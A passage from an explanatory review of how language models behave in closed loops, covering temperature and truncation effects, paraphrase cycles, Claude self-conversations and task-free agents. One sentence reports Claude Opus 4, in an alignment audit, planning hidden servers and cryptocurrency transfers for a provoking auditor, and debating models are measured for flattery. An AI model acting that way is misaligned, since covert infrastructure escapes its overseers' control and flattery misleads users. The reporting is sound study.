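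These texts were much longer, at a length of 10,000, and they reveal a limit that would not appear in shorter ones. Between T = 0.7 and 1.0, power-law correlations held up to distances of about 2,000 words and then disappeared. Over distances of up to 6,000 words, Qwen's texts showed no reliable power law at any temperature. Mikhaylovskiy describes text at moderate temperatures as often locally consistent but without the overall consistency of human writing. Some long runs at those temperatures went from gibberish back to readable prose and then decayed again.

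In a third study, *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) found different boundaries. They asked how well an ideal classifier could tell outputs sampled just below a given temperature from outputs sampled just above it. For one prompt in Pythia-70M, the difference between the two sets of outputs peaked near T = 0.02 and near T = 0.5. They call the three resulting ranges frozen, coherent and disordered.

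The coherent range probably begins so low because the outputs were only ten tokens long. The median repetition loop in GPT-2 is 23 tokens, so most loops could not complete even once in ten tokens. Output that looks coherent over ten tokens can turn out to be repetitive when a run at the same temperature continues to two hundred.

Arnold and colleagues are cautious about the upper boundary. They found a similar change in a trivial model that draws words by their overall frequency, regardless of the surrounding words. Words in that model don't influence one another, so its change cannot be collective like the loss of magnetism. They conclude that "crossover" is perhaps the better term. The boundaries also depended strongly on the prompt, though many prompts showed a change near T = 1, at a much lower temperature, or at both.

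Power laws are doubtful evidence of a critical temperature too, because they can arise without one. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, built artificial languages in which a topic symbol at the top of a tree produces subtopics, these produce further symbols, and the lowest level is the text. They could calculate the exact probability of every next token, so no training error could affect the result. In their main test, they sampled texts of 1,024 tokens at a range of temperatures, and the correlations stayed close to a power law at every temperature. The strength of the correlations and how steeply they fell changed smoothly with temperature.

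This follows from the shape of the tree. Suppose each step along the branches multiplies the correlation between two symbols by q, a number below one. Two neighbouring words may share a parent, while two distant words connect only through a symbol much higher up. If every symbol produces two others, doubling the distance between words adds about two steps to the path, one up and one down, and so multiplies the correlation by q². With q = 0.8, each doubling leaves 64% of the correlation. Losing a fixed fraction per doubling produces a power law, whatever the value of q below one. A higher temperature roughly corresponds to a lower q, so the correlation still follows a power law, but a steeper one.

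This result removes one argument for a critical temperature in language models but does not show that they lack one, as Kühn and Rosenow acknowledge. Their languages have a rigid tree structure and nothing like the self-reinforcement that pulls a language model into a loop. The integrated correlation, which changes from growing with length to levelling off, is better evidence for a transition.

That evidence comes from texts of around a thousand tags, and extending it to endless runs conflicts with the escape law. If order persists at every distance below T = 1, runs at those temperatures never lose their repetitive patterns. But by the escape law, every loop eventually ends if the logit gap levels off, as it did in most of Farid's loops. The integrated correlation should then stop growing once runs move on to unrelated text. Persistent order and the escape law could both hold if a run keeps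 falling back into a loop that is still in its context, but these texts are too short to test that.

Nakaishi and colleagues expect text sampled away from the critical temperature to stay natural only up to some length, which grows as the temperature approaches the critical value. They suggest that modern models rarely repeat themselves at low temperatures because this length now exceeds what most tasks require. If so, a temperature that works for a conversation may fail in a loop left running for days.

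### How many tokens the program lets in

Nakaishi and colleagues and Mikhaylovskiy sampled from the whole vocabulary, but programs in everyday use usually apply a truncation rule. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, found that the choice of rule can determine whether a high temperature does any harm. In one test, agents running on Qwen3.5-9B tried to fix 100 real software problems from GitHub, and a fix counted only if it passed the project's own tests. At T = 1, agents fixed 33 to 37 problems under every rule. At T = 2, agents using top-p fixed none, while agents using a rule called top-nσ fixed 51.

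Top-nσ works directly on the logits, keeping every token whose logit lies within n standard deviations of the highest one. Temperature divides all the logits by the same number, which shrinks their distances and their standard deviation equally, so it never changes which tokens are kept. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.82. With n = 1 the cutoff is 1.18, and only the first token is kept. At T = 2 the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, the standard deviation falls to 0.41 and the cutoff to 0.59, and still only the first token is kept. Top-p, by contrast, went from keeping two tokens to keeping all three.

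The difference is much larger in a real vocabulary. At one step in a story by Llama 3.1 8B, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens top-p admitted from 4 to 51,845, while top-nσ admitted the same 3 at both temperatures. The table shows the median number of tokens admitted per step when ten models wrote fiction, alongside the coding agents' results.

| Truncation rule | Tokens admitted, T = 1 | Tokens admitted, T = 2 | Problems fixed, T = 1 | Problems fixed, T = 2 |
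|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | all | 34 | 0 |
| Top-k (50) | 51 | 51 | 37 | 0 |
| Top-p (0.9) | 2 | 89,581 | 36 | 0 |
| Top-H (0.4) | 1 | 54 | 33 | 0 |
| Min-p (0.1) | 1 | 14 | 35 | 16 |
| P-less | 1 | 21 | 33 | 50 |
| Top-nσ (1) | 1 | 1 | 36 | 51 |

Min-p keeps tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token. P-less keeps tokens that are at least as likely as the chance that two randomly drawn tokens would match, and Top-H limits the entropy, or spread, of the kept set. At T = 2, P-less keeps a higher median number of tokens than min-p but still does much better, so the medians don't fully explain the results. They also don't show the occasional steps at which either of these two rules keeps thousands of tokens.

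With top-nσ, the same model fixed 46 of 100 fresh problems at both temperatures, so the earlier rise from 36 to 51 is not good evidence that a higher temperature helps. With top-p, it again fixed none at T = 2.

Coding agents fail so completely because a command has to be exact. At T = 1.5, agents using top-p produced 6.6 malformed commands per attempt, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ. A small error rate per token is enough to cause this. If each token had a 1% chance of being junk, independently of the others, a command of 50 tokens would contain no junk 61% of the time, and a text of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. Prose can still be understood with a few bad tokens, but in a feedback loop each one stays in the context. Roush and colleagues think such errors accumulate in long runs until the model cannot recover, much as Holtzman and colleagues argued about GPT-2.

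To test the explanation, Roush and colleagues truncated first, choosing which tokens to keep at T = 1, and then applied the higher temperature only to those tokens. Most programs do the reverse. In forced texts of 8,000 tokens, min-p, P-less and Top-H scored between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 10 with this order even at T = 3, compared with 1.1 or 1.2 in the usual order. The flatter probabilities did no harm as long as no extra tokens were kept.

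The change helped top-p only partly, because top-p admits many unlikely tokens at uncertain steps even at T = 1. It barely helped top-k. The same settings can also give different results in llama.cpp, because it truncates before applying temperature.

The stated temperature is a poor measure of how random a run is. Under top-nσ, only one token was available at 52% of steps, and a temperature of 2 changes nothing at those steps. The effect of temperature also depends on the model. At T = 1.5, top-p admitted a median of one token for Gemma 4 31B, compared with between 28,000 and 143,000 for three other models. Gemma's coding agents did about equally well under every sampling rule. Roush and colleagues suspect that a built-in limit on the size of Gemma's logits keeps its probabilities concentrated, but they did not test this separately.

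### Decline at ordinary temperatures

A good truncation rule prevents incoherent text, but the quality of a long text still declines. Roush and colleagues asked ten models with 1 to 120 billion parameters to write novels and prevented them from stopping before 16,000 tokens. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded 1,500-token stretches on a scale from 1 to 10. At T = 1, scores started at about 5 and ended at about 2.5 under all of the truncation rules.

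Most of the texts ended in a loop. At T = 1, 95% did with top-p and 100% with top-nσ, the same as with greedy decoding. At T = 2, no top-p texts looped, but only because they were word salad from the first paragraph on, and they scored 1.0 throughout. Top-nσ texts scored 5.1 at the start and 2.4 at the end, almost the same as at T = 1, and 71% of them still looped.

Six newer models started higher, at about 7, and ended at about 4. A language model gave all these scores. A second model from another family ranked the combinations of rule and temperature almost identically, but no human readers checked either model's judgements.

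Removing the loops did not restore the quality. A penalty called DRY, which discourages tokens that would extend an earlier sequence, cut loops at T = 1 from 95–100% to 27–38%, but the average score changed by at most 0.2 points. Roush and colleagues also forced top-nσ to keep at least two tokens at every step. At T = 2 this cut loops from 75% to 2% but did not change the quality. The same change made coding agents worse, because it left a second token available even where only one was correct. At T = 2 their malformed commands rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per attempt.

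Part of the decline comes from forcing a model to go on after it would have stopped. When Roush and colleagues let the models end their turns and answered each time with "Continue.", the last stretch at T = 1 scored between 3.8 and 4.5. Half the texts looped with top-p, but only 4% did without any truncation rule. The texts without truncation started lower, at 4.2, but ended at 4.4, so the setting that did worst at high temperatures held up best in this test. There were only about 42 texts per setting, but this test is the closest of the group to a chat model running on its own output. It suggests that a truncation rule that helps at high temperatures can make a run at T = 1 more likely to loop.

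### Context length as a second control

The effect of a given temperature can also depend on how much text is already in the context. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports how often models generated text endlessly while answering questions about documents. This almost never happened at any temperature with 32,000 tokens of context, but it became more common at 128,000. At 200,000 tokens, even strong models did it under greedy decoding. Qwen3 Next 80B did so in 4.8% of answers and GLM 4.7 in 2.6%, though neither had at 32,000. In eight of the ten affected models, the rate fell with each increase in temperature, from 0 to 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0.

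A long context also makes high temperatures riskier when the model has to recall something exactly. Roush and colleagues hid 16 labelled values in novels of 8,000 to one million tokens and asked for each one. At T = 1, the choice of truncation rule made little difference. At T = 1.5 and one million tokens, models using top-nσ retrieved 75% of the values, compared with 59% for top-p and 48% without truncation.

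This probably happens because the model becomes less certain of the answer as the novels get longer. The entropy of the answer's first token rose from 0.02 nats in the shortest novels to 0.37 in the longest, equivalent to going from 1.02 equally likely tokens to 1.45. With a loose truncation rule, this extra uncertainty leads the model to sample more wrong digits.

When six models instead continued existing novels from points 2,000 to 128,000 tokens in, the advantage of the tight rules over the loose ones at T = 1.3 and 1.6 stayed between 1.2 and 1.6 points, with no trend. Roush and colleagues conclude that the trouble comes from how much a model writes and that how much it reads has no measurable effect. In a closed loop that keeps its whole transcript, however, the model reads what it wrote, so the two amounts are the same. As such a run grows, a low temperature probably becomes more likely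 to trap it, and a high one more likely to corrupt a name or number from its early cycles.

A loop that passes on only its latest text avoids this growth, but temperature still matters. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), four chat models reworded texts over 50 cycles. Under greedy decoding, the texts quickly settled into a small set of recurring versions. Sampling delayed or prevented this, and longer starting texts generally led to more distinct versions. A greedy run repeats the same versions indefinitely after one exact recurrence, whereas a model that samples may reword the same sentence differently the next time.

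## Where a model talking to itself ends up

A model in a closed loop can keep changing its wording and still return to the same few versions of a sentence, the same mood or the same subject. Researchers have observed this when a model repeatedly reworks a single text and when two copies of a chat model talk to each other. In the second case, everything either copy reads after the opening instruction was written by the same model.

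### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then to paraphrase the results, and so on for 15 rounds. The wording soon began to alternate between two versions, although even a short sentence has many possible paraphrases. In one run on GPT-4o-mini, a sentence about the US Senate's filibuster went from "serves as a safeguard" in round 7 to "acts as a protection" in round 8 and back to the first wording in round 9.

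To measure the alternation, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one from two rounds before. They used the edit distance d, which is roughly the share of characters one has to change to turn one text into the other. The score is

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

where Tᵢ is the text after round i. A run that returned to exactly the same wording every second round would score 1. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86, GPT-4o 0.81 and Llama 3 70B only 0.60. An ordinary paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68, so a run that never came back would probably score somewhere near 0.3. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, which means the score alone can't tell a two-step cycle from a fixed point. A comparison of every round with every other settles the matter: versions from even rounds resembled one another, as did versions from odd rounds, while neighbours differed more.

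The cycle has two steps because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so a model asked to reword B will often produce A. Wang and colleagues checked this by showing the model the current and previous versions and requiring a text that differed from both. The shortest possible cycle then has three versions, and the models did settle into one of that length. Other reversible tasks also produced two-step cycles, with scores of 0.86 for polishing a text and 0.87 for translating it back and forth.

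Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to self-reinforcement, but it can't work in quite the same way as in a repetition loop, because in the basic paraphrase loop the model sees only the latest version and has no earlier copies to imitate. The return to earlier wordings must come from the model's weights, which make a few wordings far more probable than the rest. Consistent with this, the models became more certain of each new version as the rounds went on, and predicting the previous version from the new one became almost as easy as predicting the new one from the previous one.

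The cycle persisted through several kinds of interference. It continued when the program chose at random among four differently worded instructions, and when GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B took turns. The second result suggests that different companies' models favour similar wordings. Editing 5% of the text after each round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits substituted synonyms, and to 0.62 when they swapped words. An elaborate prompt requiring varied grammar and syntax lowered it from 0.80 to 0.67.

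A higher temperature made successive versions differ more but did not break the cycle, and even higher temperatures produced nonsense. This test understates the effect of temperature, because in each round the program sampled ten candidates and passed on the most probable one, which undoes much of the added randomness. When Wang and colleagues picked a candidate at random instead, the cycle weakened. Similarly, in *Markovian Generation Chains*, ordinary sampling delayed or prevented exact recurrence.

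### What the instruction decides

Not every instruction makes a text settle. Tacheny ran two loops of 50 cycles on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at a temperature of 0.8, both starting from a sentence about music's power to connect people. In one loop, the instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural and keep its meaning. In the other, it was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way".

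Tacheny scored the similarity of texts on a scale fitted to human judgements, where 1 means the same meaning. In the rewriting loop, consecutive texts scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the opening sentence levelled off near 0.75. In the negating loop, consecutive texts mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the opening sentence stayed mostly below 0.2, and no cluster formed. The same model can therefore converge or fail to converge, depending on what it is prompted to do with its own output.

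These results come from one starting sentence and one model, so they show that both outcomes are possible but give little evidence of how common each is. The number of clusters found in the rewriting loop also depended on how tight a cluster had to be, falling from five at the strictest setting to two at the middle setting and one at the loosest.

The method would also wrongly count a loop as exploratory if it alternated forever between a claim and its opposite, because a cluster requires consecutive texts to resemble each other. An instruction to negate the text might produce such a loop. Tacheny reports that the texts did not recur, but the two similarity measures compare each text only with the one before it and with the opening sentence. Comparing texts two rounds apart, as Wang and colleagues do, would be a better check.

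### Two copies of Claude

In a free conversation, the prompt gives no such instruction, and the model's own habits mostly determine where the conversation goes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which reports the model's safety tests, describes 200 conversations between two copies of the model. Each lasted 30 turns and began with a message such as "You have complete freedom".

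In 90–100% of conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively, and by turn 30 most had turned to themes of cosmic unity, with Sanskrit words, emoji and messages containing only blank space or a stage direction for silence. Anthropic named this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not intentionally trained for it. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish recall having seen such transcripts online but still being surprised when the pattern appeared in ordinary experiments.

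The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Some averages, however, depend heavily on a few extreme runs. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of transcripts, and a single transcript contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total across all transcripts. That conversation had evidently fallen into an ordinary repetition loop after its theme settled.

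Anthropic's 90–100% figure is the share of conversations that include talk about consciousness. For the blissful ending, the card gives only "most". People often apply the figure to the ending by mistake. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, for instance, gives about 100% as the share of conversations that reach it.

A year later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compared several generations of Claude, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Each conversation opened with a variation on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The topics the models discussed and the way their conversations ended had changed.

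| Model | Most common subject | A common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Single emoji back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The blissful ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. The average number of emoji per conversation was 1,306 for Opus 4.1, 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

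The change of subject is less clear-cut than the change of ending. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's. Yet when Mythos Preview discussed uncertainty, it was most often about its own experience, and a typical opening was to ask the other copy what its experience was like "right now". Different categories could have put many of those conversations under consciousness. The newer model seems to differ more in its attitude to consciousness than in whether it discusses it.

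Some conversations began with the copies inventing a small task to pursue together, such as writing a sonnet, but this structure faded within a few turns. Anthropic observed that all the models lacked direction without an external objective. (Whether an end state shows what a model prefers is a separate question.)

These results may not describe current models. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists no self-conversation test in its table of contents, and neither does Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5.

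### Conversations that cannot end

When Anthropic let the copies of Claude Opus 4 end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, as in the other runs, but they typically stopped before any spiritual exchange, emoji or silence. These later stages therefore occur mostly in conversations that continue after the model would have ended them.

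The way Claude Mythos Preview's conversations with itself end also supports this. In one example Anthropic published, the two copies finished their sonnet, said goodbye and promised to let each other have the last word. The program then prompted another turn, so the goodbyes continued. A chat model has to write something whenever the program calls it, and a single emoji is about as close to stopping as the format allows. The novels that Roush and colleagues forced models to continue got worse partly for the same reason.

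The seven-turn average comes from a single model. Bliss usually appeared later than that, so the result doesn't show that a copy that chose to continue for 30 turns would have avoided it.

A similar sequence appeared in a test where a user sent Mythos Preview the word "hi" over and over. For about seven turns the model gave confused replies and remarked on the pattern. It then chose a way to fill the turns, often a serial story with a growing cast of animals, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, with climaxes planned for round-numbered messages. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji or a bare "hi". The model had only its own earlier replies to build on, but these kept it inventing for far longer than most self-conversations stayed interesting. Perhaps the rising message count gave it something to organise the story around.

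### Other companies' models

In February 2026, a researcher informally ran the same kind of self-conversation on models from many developers, using five open-ended prompts and 30 turns for each. Most of the leading models ended in a recognisable pattern. Copies of GPT-5.2 designed systems, with rules, code and numbered revisions. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast ended up producing strings of grandiose, invented compound words. Claude models tended towards stillness and farewells, though Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others.

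These are one person's readings of a handful of conversations per model, but they suggest that the tone of the opening doesn't by itself explain the spiritual replies in Anthropic's tests. Openings such as "You have complete freedom" are permissive and faintly spiritual, which might invite such replies, but GPT-5.2 received openings of the same kind and produced engineering documents. Claude Opus 4 also reached the blissful state without such openings. In Anthropic's alignment tests, where an auditor gave it specific tasks or roles, about 13% of interactions reached that state within 50 turns. One of them had started with the model planning a network of hidden servers and cryptocurrency transfers for an auditor who was trying to provoke dangerous behaviour.

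A system prompt that ruled out designing systems only delayed the pattern. The copies of GPT-5.2 began by chatting normally, but by turn 22 they had produced a branching decision procedure. When the opening also told them to talk about climbing, they stayed on climbing but ended up diagnosing chains of failure in a climber's technique. Instructions can apparently control the subject of a conversation more easily than its manner.

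### Debates with a fixed subject

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, separated subject from manner more carefully. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial social and policy questions for 20 turns, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. In some debates both sides were copies of one model, and in others they were different models. (Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for only ten turns, to save money.)

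Ko and Geiping turned each reply into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then subtracted the average vector for that debate topic, so the result reflected how a model wrote more than what it was discussing. Conversations between copies of the same model started close together for all the models. Over the turns they moved apart, with each model's conversations moving towards a different region.

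Ko and Geiping computed a basin separation score to judge whether the models' end regions were separate. The numerator is the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, taken over every pair of replies across the two models. The denominator is the typical squared distance of the first model's final replies from their own centre. Ko and Geiping read any score above one as a sign that the nearest region lies outside the model's own spread.

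Every model scored above one, but it could not have done otherwise. The average squared distance between replies from two groups equals the spread of the first group, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. Dividing by the spread of the first gives

score = 1 + (spread of the second + squared distance between centres) / spread of the first.

Two models whose replies covered exactly the same region, with the same spread, would score 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.08 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.31, while four of the eight models scored below 2, with Nemotron lowest at 1.50. The score can't settle whether the regions are separate, because in 384 dimensions two groups with a low score can still differ cleanly in one direction if they vary widely in all the others.

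The checks on roles and randomness are more persuasive. When Ko and Geiping gave both copies the neutral role of discussant, different models' conversations still diverged from each other, so the regions don't come only from the for-and-against roles. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds returned to similar regions. A different method of turning text into vectors gave similar results.

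The regions also correspond to habits that a reader would notice. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, scored every turn from 0 to 1 for traits such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.331 for comments about the conversation itself, and the next-highest model, Qwen 3.5, scored 0.116. Nemotron scored 0.837 for agreement, while Grok 4.1 scored 0.123. Haiku 4.5 was also the model that most often made the conversation its subject in Anthropic's free conversations, in 50% of cases. Two groups independently found the same habit in the same model with quite different openings, which is the best evidence so far that such habits come from the model rather than the test.

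### When two different models talk

Most models kept much of their own manner when they talked to a different model instead of a copy of themselves. Ko and Geiping measured the distance between two models' final replies in both settings. Over 17 pairs, the distance was 23.6% smaller on average when the models talked to each other. It shrank by 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and grew slightly for Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

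They also measured how far each model moved towards its partner, on a scale where 0 is its usual end point and 1 is the partner's. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.665 of the way and Claude Haiku 0.266. Some apparent movement would occur even if the models ignored each other. If one debate between copies happened to end unusually far from the partner's region, a fresh debate would probably end closer to it by chance. The shrinking distance between partners doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence of influence.

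Partners also picked up one another's traits. Models commented on the conversation more when they debated with Haiku, and flattered more when they debated with GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Adding a second model for variety can therefore also pull the conversation towards that model's habits. In an odd example from the informal survey, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a colour for mutual recognition between AIs and wrote a covenant to honour it. Sonnet then remarked that they were probably stuck in a loop, but Grok carried on, and the conversation trailed off into silence.

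### Falling back to the base model

One proposed explanation is that a long self-conversation becomes so different from the model's training dialogues that post-training loses its influence and the model behaves like its base model. If so, end states should look like raw text continuation and should be similar across models built on the same base.

Some failures look like a model continuing a document. In one conversation from the survey, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a marker that opens the human's turn, then claimed to have been a person all along. A model continuing a transcript might well do that, because the human speaks next.

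The survey's comparison of training stages is evidence against a return to the base model as a general explanation. It covered OLMo, an open model family whose developers publish versions from many points in training. Early in supervised fine-tuning, copies of OLMo 3 repeated lists of safety rules. Later in that stage, whatever the opening, they exchanged identical paragraphs in a two-step cycle. After further training on human-style preferences, the conversations became varied, and late in reinforcement learning most of them turned into serene, meditative verse. All these versions came from the same or closely related base models, yet their end states differed with the post-training. Each version had only a few conversations, so the exact order of stages may not hold up, but a simple return to the base model would not have produced such differences.

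### Drift from the assistant

A less drastic explanation is that the model gradually drifts from the helpful character that post-training gave it, without becoming a base model. Ko and Geiping cite two studies of this persona drift. Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. Lu and colleagues (2026) identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity along which it moves during long conversations. The movement was most noticeable when the conversation turned to the model's own nature or the user was vulnerable.

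On this account, a model's position on the axis should change as the conversation approaches its end state, and conversations about the model itself should move it furthest. Claude models talk about themselves in free self-conversations, so the account fits them well. It fits GPT-5.2 badly, because GPT-5.2 writes very detailed decision procedures, which is an exaggerated form of what assistants normally do. Mythos Preview's polite failure to say goodbye also sounds like an assistant. Anthropic's self-conversation results cover topics, endings and word counts but not internal activity, so they can't show whether the copies moved along the axis before the bliss began.

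### A character with gaps

Perhaps the assistant was never a complete character for the model to drift away from. Ko and Geiping attribute this idea to an essay by nostalgebraist (2025), which describes the assistant as an underspecified fictional character. Post-training teaches the model how the assistant answers questions, but little about what the assistant does when nobody asks one. The model has to fill the gap from everything else it has learned, including how people write about artificial minds. Marks and colleagues hold a similar view, that a chat model continues a dialogue in which one speaker is an assistant.

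This explanation predicts that two assistants with no task will talk about being AIs, which Claude models mostly did. Changes in post-training should also change how the conversations end, as they seem to have done between Opus 4.1 and Mythos Preview. But the explanation could fit almost any theme after the fact. It would be more convincing if someone trained two versions of a model with different descriptions of the assistant's free time and correctly predicted where each version's conversations would end up. It also doesn't explain why a conversation takes 20 or 30 turns to reach its final theme.

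### Small biases that add up

Recursion could explain the delay. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares a self-conversation to asking an image model to copy its own picture repeatedly, which turns a tiny bias into an obvious one. If each reply expressed a theme 20% more strongly than the one before, the theme would be 3.6 times as strong after seven turns and 237 times as strong after thirty. Text can't keep intensifying at that rate, so the conversation would soon reach a limit, such as a message made entirely of symbols.

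This explains why Claude Opus 4 moved gradually from philosophy to gratitude to bliss, and why copies that stopped after about seven turns never reached bliss. It also predicts that a partner with other aims will weaken the effect. The blissful state did appear less often in Anthropic's audits than in free conversations, even though the audits allowed more turns.

But not every bias grows. After each turn, Ko and Geiping asked the models to rate their agreement with the statement under discussion from 1 to 5. With neutral roles, each model settled at its own level, with Grok 4.1 on the supportive side and Claude Haiku below the midpoint, and did not become steadily more extreme.

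Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model's trained character determines where the conversation ends up. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, which made it "kind of a hippie" with a slight bias towards talking about consciousness, and a conversation between two copies amplifies that bias. Combining character with recursion explains the differences between model generations better than recursion alone could. Opus 4.1 and Mythos Preview each talked to a copy of itself for 30 turns from the same openings, and only Opus 4.1 ended in bliss.

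## What agents do when they are given no task

The small projects that copies of Claude invented in conversation soon faded, but an agent with tools and a lasting memory can keep working on a plan from one cycle to the next. Researchers can therefore look for self-set goals, which are goals that a model states and acts on but that were not in the prompt.

Agents given no task have set their own goals, and in some experiments they did so in every run. But the prompts in those experiments usually told the agent to choose something. When the prompts were less directive, most agents read whatever files they found and produced nothing.

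### Eighteen runs with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading 2025 models in a loop with no stopping condition. In each cycle, the model alternated between reasoning and using tools, a design known as ReAct, and then wrote a reflection and a plan. The program then called the model again with that text and its earlier messages in the input.

The agent could write, read, search and delete entries in a memory that lasted across cycles. It could also message a human operator, who answered but did not start conversations. It could not run code or change anything outside the experiment. If its reflections became too similar, the program sent the agent a notice, though this rarely happened in runs of ten cycles.

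The system prompt described the model as "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" that could do what it wanted. It also included an explanation of the cycles and the memory, the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore", and a wish that the model have an enjoyable time.

Each model had three runs of ten cycles, at temperatures from 0 to 0.2. Szeider found three patterns. In seven runs the agent built projects, in four it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in seven it theorised about its own nature.

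| Model | Temperature | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Theorised about itself | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

Three of the six models followed a single pattern in all their runs. Randomly shuffling the 18 labels would make three or more models this consistent only about 1% of the time, so the model probably affects which pattern a run follows. However, the categories are less firm than they appear in the table, because Szeider derived them from the same 18 runs and they overlap. For example, Grok 4's project was to engineer emotions as memory functions, and one of the Opus runs classed as theorising included experiments on forgetting.

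Low temperature could also make a model's runs resemble each other, although Grok 4, which ran at a temperature of 0, was the only model to show all three patterns. Its runs could have differed because the operator replied differently or because the service computed the probabilities slightly differently.

### From ant colonies to a list of bugs

In one ten-cycle run, o3 first gave itself the objective to "build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". The phrase "continuous exploration" came from the system prompt. The agent then chose to study how complex behaviour emerges in ant colonies, a subject the prompt did not suggest.

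Computer scientists have turned that behaviour into a method for finding good routes, called ant colony optimisation. Simulated ants leave pheromone on the routes they take, later ants prefer strongly marked routes, and the marks evaporate over time. The agent looked at how such methods fail. Between cycles 3 and 5 it proposed adding a negative pheromone to mark bad routes, and wrote pseudocode for the new algorithm. Its formula divided by

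1 + τ^γ,

where τ is the amount of negative pheromone and γ sets how strongly it repels. With γ = 2, a route with no negative pheromone keeps its full attraction, while a route with three units keeps only a tenth.

In cycles 6 and 7, the agent analysed a small case with two routes to work out when the algorithm would settle and when it would oscillate. It also connected the idea to reward shaping, which steers a learning program with extra rewards and penalties, and concluded that negative pheromone could shield against hazardous actions. It then planned a test of this in a simple grid world and wrote a Python script for it.

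The agent could not run the script, so in cycle 10 it traced through the code in text. It predicted far fewer failures with the shield than without it, and found four bugs. One was a possible division by zero, which the agent had earlier praised its formula for avoiding. The run ended with a plan to fix the bugs.

The agent's project meets the definition of a self-set aim, since the prompt never mentioned ants or algorithms and the agent kept working on the subject until the end. Nobody ran the code, so it is unknown whether the algorithm works. The scaffold began every cycle with the full history and the agent's latest plan in the input, which made continuing the project the most obvious thing to do.

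### What the operator supplied

A run was an open loop if the operator answered a question. Runs of o3 came closest to a closed loop, averaging fewer than one message to the operator, while runs of the two Claude models averaged about eight. The models that wrote most about themselves also received the most human input. Agents that ask about their own nature may have more to ask a person, but the operator's answers did influence what the agents did next.

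In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the operator about its purpose. The operator replied that the aim was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom" to investigate its interests. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. The operator gave it examples of emergence and helped it distinguish its informational environment from the hardware it ran on. By cycle 6, the agent had combined these answers into a description of itself.

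The agent then tested whether it could predict its own behaviour, writing that it would begin cycle 9 by messaging the operator about predictability in complex systems. When the cycle began, it read its self-description from memory instead. It attributed this to an impulse to ground itself in its purpose, and replaced the prediction with a vaguer one that would be easier to fulfil. The failed prediction shows that an intention formed only one cycle earlier can be in the model's input and still not determine what the model does next.

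The operator also redirected one of Claude Opus 4.1's runs. The agent had connected its own identity to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof. When the operator challenged this, the agent admitted to "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to scientific theories of consciousness. Near the end, it asked what would count as winning in their exchange. The operator answered that the game was not infinite, "since I'm mortal", and the agent made being finite the theme of its conclusions.

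Even an agent that reflects on its discontinuous existence is elaborating on its instructions, because every agent's system prompt included the sentence "You exist in cycles".

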